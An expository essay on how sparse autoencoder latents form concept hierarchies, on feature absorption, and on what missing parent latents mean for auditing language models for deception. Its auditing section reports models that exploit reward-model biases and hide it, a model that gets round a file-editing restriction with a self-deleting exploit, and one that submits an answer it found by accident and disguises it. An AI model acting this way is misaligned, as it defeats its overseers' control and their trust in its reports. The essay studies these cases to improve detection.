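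Suppose the four attributes are latents and the dictionary also has a latent for sparrows. The training objective can reward turning a general latent off when a specific one fires. If the *eggs* latent stays off for sparrows as a result, the table loses one of its nine ticks.

Seven concepts remain. *Egg-layers* disappears because no latent fires on all three of sparrow, penguin and salmon. Feathers no longer implies eggs. The *eggs* and *swims* columns are now identical, which adds a false implication that everything that lays eggs swims. A fifth column for the *sparrow* latent wouldn't restore *egg-layers*, since *sparrow* was already its own concept.

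A larger table would hide some of this. If it also had eagles, with feathers, flight and eggs all marked, then *eggs* and *swims* would differ again and a concept of egg-layers would return, but without sparrows. The implication from feathers to eggs would hold for two of the three birds. One could accept implications that hold most of the time, which data miners call association rules, but that means choosing a coverage threshold and accepting the false parents that coverage lets through. Formal concept analysis derives the lattice from the table alone, so it cannot detect a missing tick.

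### Which concepts a set of latents can isolate

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang and colleagues build this kind of table for sparse autoencoders, with inputs as the objects and latents as the attributes. A set of latents picks out the inputs on which all of them fire. Latents that each respond to several things can therefore fire together on a narrower range of inputs.

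The paper starts with the case where the latents can be chosen freely. Because a ReLU latent's boundary is flat, a latent that fires on two points also fires on every point between them. A finite set of latents can therefore isolate a concept exactly when the concept's convex hull contains no outside inputs. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the concept's points and every straight line between any two points in the region. If there are infinitely many inputs, outside inputs must also not come arbitrarily close to any point of the hull. A single latent requires a stricter condition, that the concept's hull and the hull of all other inputs be apart.

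If a concept's members lie at 1 and 2 on a line and two non-members lie at 0 and 3, no single latent can isolate the members, but a latent that fires above 0.5 and another that fires below 2.5 can do it together. With another non-member at 1.5, no number of latents can isolate the members, because every latent that fires at both 1 and 2 also fires at 1.5. Likewise, however large the dictionary, recovering a taxonomy requires the convex hull of the birds to exclude everything that isn't a bird, and the hull of the sparrows to exclude all other birds.

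The condition applies to ReLU latents. Under the TopK rule, more active latents can switch a latent off in the middle of its region, so the region can have holes. The condition also concerns what could exist, which training may not find.

For a dictionary that already exists, there is a closure test:

1. Find every latent that fires on all the inputs in the concept.
2. Find every input on which all of those latents fire.
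3. Compare this set with the concept.

If at least one latent passes step 1 and the sets match, the dictionary can isolate the concept exactly. Any extra inputs are ones that intersecting latents can't separate from the concept. In the animal table, *egg-layers* passes before the deletion, but afterwards no latent passes step 1.

In absorption, a latent that someone labelled "bird" fails to fire on some birds, such as sparrows. A latent that fires on every bird must also fire on every sparrow, whatever the training objective, so the "bird" latent never covered all birds and its label was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest listing the implications that would hold if a label were correct and checking each against the activations.

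In their experiments on clusters of points in a plane, combining latents helped a lot. For one cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, while a set of seven had 0.887. Across ten image classes and five review ratings, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best ReLU score from more than one latent. When photographs of tench, a kind of fish, were left out of the dictionary's training, the best set of TopK latents still detected them with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when they were included.

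A lattice can show a hierarchy even when the labels have none, so reading taxonomies off it is risky. In one set of overlapping clusters, no label was a parent or child of another, but the regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours on average, while the regions for outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. The positions of the latents' boundaries produced this apparent hierarchy, not the meanings of the labels.

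### The lattice of a language model's latents

The same paper studied a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using 36 dictionaries and 168,964 tokens from the first-letter task. Prefixes form nested concepts because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s".

The exact closure test was useless here because it requires a latent to fire on every token of a concept, and in 96% of the nested pairs no latent did so for the larger concept. Lowering the requirement to 70% of the tokens and intersecting the token sets of all the latents that met it created another problem, because different latents miss different tokens. If ten latents each fire on 90% of birds and their misses are independent, all ten fire together on only 35% of birds. The intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens for 84% of letters in the TopK dictionaries and 99% in the ReLU dictionaries.

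So the researchers represented each concept by a single latent, the one that fires on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of the concept. Then they checked what happened to 58,104 nested pairs:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller concept's latent inside the larger one's | 0.8% |
| Both concepts have effectively the same latent | 39.4% |
| Neither latent's region contains the other's | 29.3% |
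| Larger concept has no sufficiently specific latent | 30.1% |
| Order reversed | 0.4% |

Neither region contained the other for 27% of prefixes paired with their letters, but for only 1.4% of random subsets of the same size, so chance doesn't explain these pairs. The cause seems to be what the latents mean. The latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", so it means something like "B near the start". A prefix such as "tw" therefore falls under the latents for both T and W, and the method picks W because that latent is smaller. Weekdays and other word lists went wrong in a similar way, with 60% having a latent outside the one for their broader group, compared with 13% for random subsets.

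The 0.8% figure makes the dictionaries look worse than they are, though. Where a letter had a usable latent, that latent covered the prefix in 96% of cases. "Tw" had T as a parent, but the rule of choosing one latent per concept hid this. The dictionaries mostly lacked a separate latent for the prefix that was active only where the letter's latent was active.

The researchers got a better hierarchy when they started from the latents instead of human concepts. For each latent, they found the smallest other latent that fired on at least 70% of the same tokens, which they call its upper neuron. A language model wrote a short rule for each latent in the pair. The pair passed if, on new tokens, the broader rule accepted the narrower latent's tokens and the narrower rule rejected the rest.

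| Share of tokens on which the upper latent fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| over 10% | 37 | 3% |

Latents for Reuters and CNN, for example, were placed under a latent for news media. Control pairs with an unrelated latent of the same size never passed the test. But 87% of the narrower latents had an upper latent in the widest group, so most of the links in the lattice are meaningless. The test also can't exclude part-whole pairs, because "beak" would fit a rule like "words about birds", while other words about birds wouldn't fit a rule for "beak".

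Some meets were concepts that no single latent represented. Among 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as chance, 31% had shared tokens that a rule described well. For example, one latent fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs for sorting and arranging, and they fired together on words for adding, inserting and deleting. Six pairs had no pattern that anyone could describe, even among latents that fired together 18 times as often as chance.

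Zhang and colleagues also argue that absorption usually isn't a child latent firing in place of its parent. In one dictionary, the S latent missed 682 tokens, and a single other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent fired on "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding", so only 56% of its tokens began with S. Across the dictionaries, none of 7,067 absorbing latents came below its parent in the lattice. This last result is weak evidence, because absorption turns the parent latent off, so even a true child would not come below its parent. The tokens are stronger evidence, because about half of those an absorbing latent fired on didn't begin with the parent's letter.

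Sparsity had a large effect on all of these results. In a TopK dictionary with about 65,000 latents, the parent was active on 41% of a child's firings at an L0 of 40, 91% at 160 and 99% at 640. Aiming for 99% would be a mistake, because at an L0 of 640 the main latent for a letter fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters.

### Attributes as half-spaces

A lattice can also come from the model's own vectors, without a dictionary. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, represents an attribute such as *can fly* by a direction d and a threshold τ. An object with vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ, so each attribute corresponds to a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. The region for *eagle* is smaller than the region for *bird* because an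 eagle must meet more conditions. Park and colleagues instead represent a child concept as its parent's vector plus an orthogonal refinement.

Real attributes don't separate perfectly, so Xiong defines a soft version of inclusion. Each concept gets a profile π with one number per attribute, the average of v·d over the concept's vectors, scaled so that the whole profile has length 1. The degree to which A is a kind of B is

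Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

The sums run over all attributes m. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns A's value into something like a probability, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B.

With two attributes, *has feathers* and *hunts*, *bird* might be (1, 0) and *eagle* (0.71, 0.71). The formula then scores "an eagle is a bird" at 0.67 and "a bird is an eagle" at 0.62, so it gets the direction right, but by a narrow margin. An attribute with a value of zero for *bird* still gets a weight of 0.69, about half the largest possible weight, so many irrelevant attributes together can outweigh the relevant ones.

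Xiong took objects from five areas of WordNet, including 7,342 from the animal area, and fitted a direction for each attribute to the last-layer vectors of three language models. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The baseline is a simpler method based on average vectors. Random directions scored about 45–50.

| Model and area | Attributes | Baseline | Is-a links | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
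| Gemma 7B, animals | 83.2 | 50.1 | 75.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |

The scores of 83.2 and 77.1 were the best in the study. Scores were lower for abstract areas such as events, where larger models helped more.

The paper also proves that the attributes produce a complete lattice, but any table of attributes would, even one filled in at random. Xiong notes in the proof that once the table is fixed, the rest is a standard result of formal concept analysis. The theorem is therefore no evidence that language models encode lattices. That evidence has to come from how well the table and the links fit.

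GPT-4o wrote the list of attributes and decided which objects had them, so the attribute scores measure how well one language model's vectors predict another language model's answers, including its mistakes. The is-a scores are a more independent test because people wrote the links in WordNet. On animals, the advantage over the baseline for those two models was real but modest, at 10–12 points.

The results for meets are harder to accept. A meet should have the attributes of both concepts, which means taking the larger value for each attribute, but Xiong's formula takes the smaller one. The formula for joins takes the larger value when it should take the smaller. The examples also look odd, since the suggested meets of *horse* and *zebra* include *pony* and *stallion*, neither of which is a zebra.

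In an earlier paper, *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) built the table from a model's predictions. They gave BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, sentences such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___", and used the probability of each animal-behaviour pair as an entry. For official languages of regions, the right answer came first up to 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a method based on the distance between vectors. For animals and their behaviour, it came first only about 8% of the time. The lattice for languages contained a concept with no common name, the regions where both German and French are official, such as Switzerland and Luxembourg.

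### Too many concepts

A table with n attributes can have up to 2ⁿ formal concepts. If 20 latents all fire on each of 20 inputs, the table has one concept. If each input instead activates all but one latent, and that latent is different for each input, every subset of the latents becomes a separate concept, for a total of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A dictionary with 16,000 latents could have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ concepts, too many to list.

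Real tables are sparser and more regular than this, but Kwuida and Ignatov warn that using the method directly on large data requires either few attributes or very sparse data. One can instead keep only concepts with many objects, or rank concepts by stability, the share of subsets of a concept's objects that have exactly the same attributes in common as the full set. *Birds* in the animal table has a stability of only one quarter, because removing either the sparrow or the penguin changes which attributes the rest share.

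Using classes of images as the objects can also keep their number small. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) do this in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, with human-readable attributes such as *feline* as the columns. They train early layers of a classifier to predict the general attributes in the lattice and later layers to predict the specific ones. This method imposes a hierarchy on a new network, so it can't reveal the hierarchy in an existing one.

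In the example with 20 latents, the lattice can also depend on the threshold above which a latent counts as firing. Soft absorption makes this a practical problem. If the *eggs* latent fires at 0.2 on sparrows and at 0.8 on penguins and salmon, a threshold of 0.1 gives the eight original concepts and a threshold of 0.5 gives seven. Xiong notes that changing the confidence level changes the lattice, and Xiong and Staab got their best results at a threshold of about 0.5 with one way of scaling the probabilities and 0.6 with another.

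Allowing exceptions, as Zhang and colleagues do with their 70% rule, makes the results less fragile, but the hierarchy may no longer be transitive. Suppose 7 of 10 sparrow inputs activate *bird*, and 70 of 100 bird inputs activate *animal*. All seven sparrow inputs could be among the 30 bird inputs that don't activate *animal*. *Sparrow* would then be under *bird*, and *bird* under *animal*, but *sparrow* would not be under *animal*. Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand and checked only some of the alternatives.

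### The fewest concepts that explain a table

One way to avoid listing every concept is to look for a few that account for all the ticks. In Boolean matrix factorisation, each factor is a set of objects and a set of attributes, and the table has a tick wherever an object and an attribute belong to the same factor.

Belohlavek and Vychodil (2010) connected this with formal concept analysis in *Discovery of optimal factors in binary data via a novel method of matrix decomposition*. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) presents their result that formal concepts can serve as the factors for any table, and that no other kind of factor can cover the table with fewer. This is because every factor is a block of ticks, and a block that isn't a formal concept can be turned into one by adding rows and columns until no more fit without covering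 an empty cell. The larger block still covers everything the old one did.

Three factors are enough for the animal table:

- *birds*, with feathers and eggs
- *flyers*, with flight
- *swimming egg-layers*, with eggs and swimming

Together they cover all nine ticks, which two factors couldn't do. Both *birds* and *swimming egg-layers* cover the penguin's tick for laying eggs. This overlap does no harm here because a cell covered twice still holds one tick, whereas an SAE would count the shared part twice.

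But *egg-layers*, the most general concept with an attribute of its own, isn't among the three, because the more specific factors already cover all its ticks. A small dictionary of formal concepts can therefore lose a parent for much the same reason that an SAE does, so recovering the hierarchy takes the lattice and not just the shortest list. *A Comparative Study of Two Methodologies for Binary Datasets Analysis* describes finding the shortest list as NP-complete, so practical methods produce good solutions that may not be the best.

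### Adding parts

An attribute implication, like activation coverage, can't distinguish kinds from parts, so *beak* can appear below *bird* in the lattice, just as *sparrow* does.

Relational concept analysis extends the method to several tables with relations between their objects. *Convergence issues in Relational Concept Analysis based on AOC-posets* (2026) credits it to work by Huchard and colleagues in 2007 and Rouane-Hacène and colleagues in 2013. For parts and wholes, one table could describe wholes and another parts:

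| Whole | Attribute | Its part | Attributes of the part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sparrow | alive | sparrow's wing | feathered, gives lift |
| airliner | carries people | airliner's wing | metal, gives lift |
| car | carries people | car's door | metal |

The procedure in *On-demand Relational Concept Analysis* (2018) begins with a separate lattice for each table. The lattice of parts contains a concept for things that give lift, which covers the sparrow's wing and the airliner's wing. The next step adds the column "has at least one part that gives lift" to the table of wholes and ticks it for the sparrow and the airliner. Rebuilding the lattice of wholes then produces a new concept, winged things. *Wing* stays in the lattice of parts, so it is never classified as a kind of bird.

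Other columns can require that all of an object's parts belong to a concept. Repeating the procedure builds longer chains. For example, feathers are parts of wings, so one round gives wings the attribute "has a feather", and the next gives birds "has a part that has a feather". Components, members and materials can each have their own relation, which matters because a part of a part is often not a part of the whole when a chain mixes these kinds. The tables can grow large, since every concept in one lattice can become a new column in another table. Xiong and Staab use tables with a single relation and name an extension to several relations as an immediate next step.

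With a feature dictionary, the hard part is getting the relation, because a list of active latents doesn't record which wing belongs to which bird. The probes that detect whether two image patches belong to the same object could supply some of the pairs, but they treat the two patches alike, so they wouldn't indicate which patch shows the part and which shows the whole.

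## What missing parent concepts mean for auditing a model

An audit of a language model is a search for harmful or unintended behaviour, such as deceiving its users. An auditor checking for deception needs to detect every form of it. A general latent can fail to fire on some of the kinds it should cover, so an auditor who watches only a latent labelled "deception" could miss some kinds of lie. This is more serious than a "bird" latent missing sparrows. Chanin and colleagues name bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where absorption could make latents too unreliable to use.

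### A latent that misses one kind of deception

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 deceptive transcripts, with 200 each of fabrication, exaggeration, impersonation, bluffing and misleading omission. The "deception" latent fires on every transcript of the first four kinds but on none of the omissions, because a narrower latent for leaving things out has absorbed the general direction. It also never fires on honest transcripts, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 80% (800 out of 1,000).

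Now suppose that the audited model never makes anything up and deceives people only by omission. The same latent has a recall of zero. Recall on a mixed test set is an average over the kinds, weighted by how common each kind is in the set:

recall = Σ (share of kind k) × (recall on kind k)

| Deceptive transcripts | Share of omissions | Recall | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced test set | 20% | 80% | 0.90 |
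| A model that omits half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| A model that only omits | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

The auditor can't choose the right row in advance, because part of the audit's purpose is to find out how the model deceives people.

### Why the strongest examples hide the gap

People usually label a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. In the example, the latent's activation is zero on the inputs it misses, so even a long list of its top inputs would not include them. The list therefore gives evidence about the latent's precision but not its recall.

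Automated labelling also uses inputs on which the latent is off, but rarely the ones that would show a label is too broad. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a standard procedure in 2025. A language model reads a latent's strongest examples, some weaker ones and random inputs on which the latent doesn't fire, then writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on new text, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true strengths. If one passage in 10,000 contains a misleading omission, 20 random passages have only a 0.2% chance of including one, so the label "deception" could get an excellent score without anyone testing it on an omission.

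Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a real gap of this sort. A latent described as firing on mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but 0.64 in French translations of the same text. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. They didn't test whether another latent had absorbed the French cases, but either way, someone relying on the label would miss them.

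### Latents and probes as detectors

Smith and colleagues tested whether latents could detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals). A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless prompts that looked harmful. One such harmless prompt asked the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

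A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. The best single latent was much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 latents did fit it, but was clearly worse than the probe on the final test. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap.

We would expect this if the dictionary had split harmful intent into many narrower latents, but there are other explanations. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or that the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions. On the final test, a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUROC 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost some of the information.

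Kantamneni and colleagues ran the comparison that Peng and colleagues review, using 113 classification tasks. For each task, they picked the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on up to 128 of them. They then used validation data to choose between this SAE probe and five ordinary methods. They selected the SAE probe on 14 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test result. Including it also didn't help on average when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. They also compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, so designs that reduce absorption haven't yet clearly produced better detectors.

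A 2026 follow-up looked at lies in particular. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples that mixed fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They used the activations of Gemma-2-27B and a dictionary with 131,072 latents. These are the results for the simplest probe:

| Lie in the test set | AUROC, activations | AUROC, latents | Recall, activations | Recall, latents |
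| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

Moustafa and colleagues correctly conclude that latents and activations perform similarly, but neither did better than guessing on three of the four kinds of lie, so the result is weak evidence about which is the better detector. The recall figures are more useful to an auditor because they fall from 86% to 11% between two kinds of lie. The probe with 93% recall had an AUROC of only 0.67, so it must also have flagged more than a quarter of the honest answers.

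### Discovering problems nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which people choose the concept beforehand. An unreliable latent does less damage when the task is to discover concepts. Suppose researchers use a dictionary to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks. They can then label the headlines themselves and test the hypothesis without the latent, so it matters little if the latent missed some of the protests. Someone who uses the latent as a detector has no later step that corrects for what it missed.

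Narrow latents can even help with discovery. Peng and colleagues describe a study of a language model that wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit". A latent for *rabbit* was active before the model started the second line, which suggested it had planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general would have been much weaker evidence.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports a result consistent with this position. Its detectors learned without unsafe examples and flagged whatever looked unusual compared with safe text. Giving one detector SAE latents instead of activations raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters.

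I think the distinction between discovery and detection is sound, but an audit involves both. Finding out what is wrong with a model is discovery, while concluding that it doesn't deceive anyone is detection and relies on latents that didn't fire.

### Latents in audits and system cards

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, and SAEs helped. The model exploited biases in the reward models used to train it and concealed this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They summed each latent's activation over many prompts and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One latent fired on many forms of bias exploitation, including needless decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote.

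This latent is close to the general one an auditor would want. But in the original Llama model, it fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who searched the labels for "exploiting reward models" would probably have missed it. The researchers don't know whether the latent would have led an audit team to the objective.

A larger test was less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them, giving it one extra tool at a time. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many text completions, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. However, the SAE tool used only 50 generic prompts, which may not have activated the latents relevant to behaviours that appear only in special situations.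 The agent also sometimes got good evidence from a tool but failed to form the right hypothesis.

Some developers also examine latents when they assess new models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists latents among the interpretability methods the company tried as practical tools. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. In one, the model got around a restriction on editing files and designed its exploit to delete itself afterwards. Latents for strategic manipulation and for concealment fired as it did so.

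In the other case, the model ran an overly broad database search and came across the answer to its task, which it wasn't supposed to see. It submitted the answer anyway and widened the confidence interval to look less suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion were active at that point. In both cases the latents added detail to transcripts that were already worrying, since the model called the first plan "sneaky" and reasoned openly about how to make the second answer look plausible. Two case studies can't show how often the same latents fail to activate during a cover-up.

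Anthropic also notes in the card that no concerning latent was active while the model wrote the search, and takes this as a sign that the search was a genuine accident. It may well have been, but the argument works only if those latents would have fired on a deliberate search, and the case study gives no recall figures for them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the same problem for whole audits, where it is unclear how auditors can know that they caught everything. One way to measure this is with auditing games, in which one team plants a problem for another to find.

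### Testing kind by kind

The simplest check is to report a latent's recall separately for each kind of deception, and to give the lowest figure along with the average. This doesn't take many transcripts. If a latent never fires on deception by omission, ten examples are enough to reveal the problem. If it fires on all of 30 independent examples of one kind, we can say with 95% confidence that its recall on that kind is at least 90%.

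The best evidence that this matters comes from probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to distinguish an honest instruction from a dishonest one. Some instructions were generic, and others targeted one of 16 kinds of deception. Across ten test sets, the generic probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each test set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

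The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the probes by their test results. They therefore also generated test data in which they knew the kind of deception in advance, and the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 kinds. No published study seems to give the same breakdown for a "deception" latent.

The check covers only the kinds of deception that someone thinks to list, and people's categories may not match the model's. Six of Natarajan and colleagues' probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave nearly identical scores. The living-room latent failed on a different language rather than a different kind of room. The list should therefore include languages and formats as well as kinds of deception.

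### Pooling a parent with its descendants

An auditor who finds the gap can flag a transcript when either the "deception" latent or the omission latent fires. In the example, this increases recall to 100%. But suppose the omission latent also fires on 10% of honest transcripts, such as short summaries. On a test set with 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts, precision is still 91%. In real use, only one transcript in 100 might be deceptive. Out of 10,000 transcripts, the auditor would then flag 100 deceptive ones and 990 honest ones, and precision would fall to 9%.

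Absorbing latents can easily cause false alarms. The "st" latent, for example, often fired on tokens starting with other letters. A weighted combination of latents can reduce the false alarms, but fitting one requires labels, and an auditor who has labels could train an ordinary probe instead. In the harmful-intent experiment, the combination of 20 latents transferred less well than the probe.

The auditor also has to find the descendants, since a flat dictionary doesn't list them. One way is to look for latents that fire on deceptive transcripts where the general latent is off. (A dictionary trained on a supplied taxonomy would list them, but only for kinds that someone had already named and labelled.)

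### Comparing the latent with a probe

An auditor can use a linear probe for deception to find gaps in a deception latent without first listing the kinds of deception. The auditor reads the transcripts where the probe gives a high score but the latent doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues used this method to find that a first-letter latent missed "short", and it worked because their first-letter probes were very accurate.

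Probes for deception are less reliable. If the training examples include no omissions, the probe may miss them just as the latent does, and agreement between the two wouldn't show that the latent detects them. Including every kind of deception in one training set may not fix this. When Moustafa and colleagues compared training sets for probes on activations, the full mixture was not the best for any of the four test sets. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes for misuse needed both varied training data and a suitable design to keep working in real use.

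When a latent and a probe disagree, the latent is sometimes right. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical sentences in a dataset with many faulty labels. According to a majority vote of three language models, a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did considerably better than a probe trained on the faulty labels. A person should therefore review disagreements instead of letting either method settle them automatically.

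The number of labels needed also varies. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. The lowest error a probe could reach fell as a power law in model size, and model size and the number of labels together predicted how well a probe would do. An auditor could use this to predict whether a probe would be accurate enough to serve as a comparison.

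### Checking what a label implies

An auditor can also check a label's implications, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. If one latent means "deception" and another means "leaving something out to mislead", the first should fire whenever the second does. The auditor can count the exceptions in unlabelled transcripts, so only the exceptions need labelling.

The model that deceives only by omission does so in one transcript out of 100. In 10,000 transcripts, the omission latent fires in 1,090 and the "deception" latent in none, so all 1,090 are exceptions. About 9% of them are deceptive, compared with 1% of all transcripts, so they are a much better place to look for deception. The other 990 are not deceptive, which means the omission latent's label was too narrow.

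This check would have exposed the gap at "short". No published study seems to have tried it on deception, where the correct answer is often less clear. People may disagree about whether a bluff in poker is deceptive, and Natarajan and colleagues' generic probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. An exception in a disputed case like these may show where the model's concept of deception ends, so the auditor has to decide which cases count as deception before counting the latent's misses.
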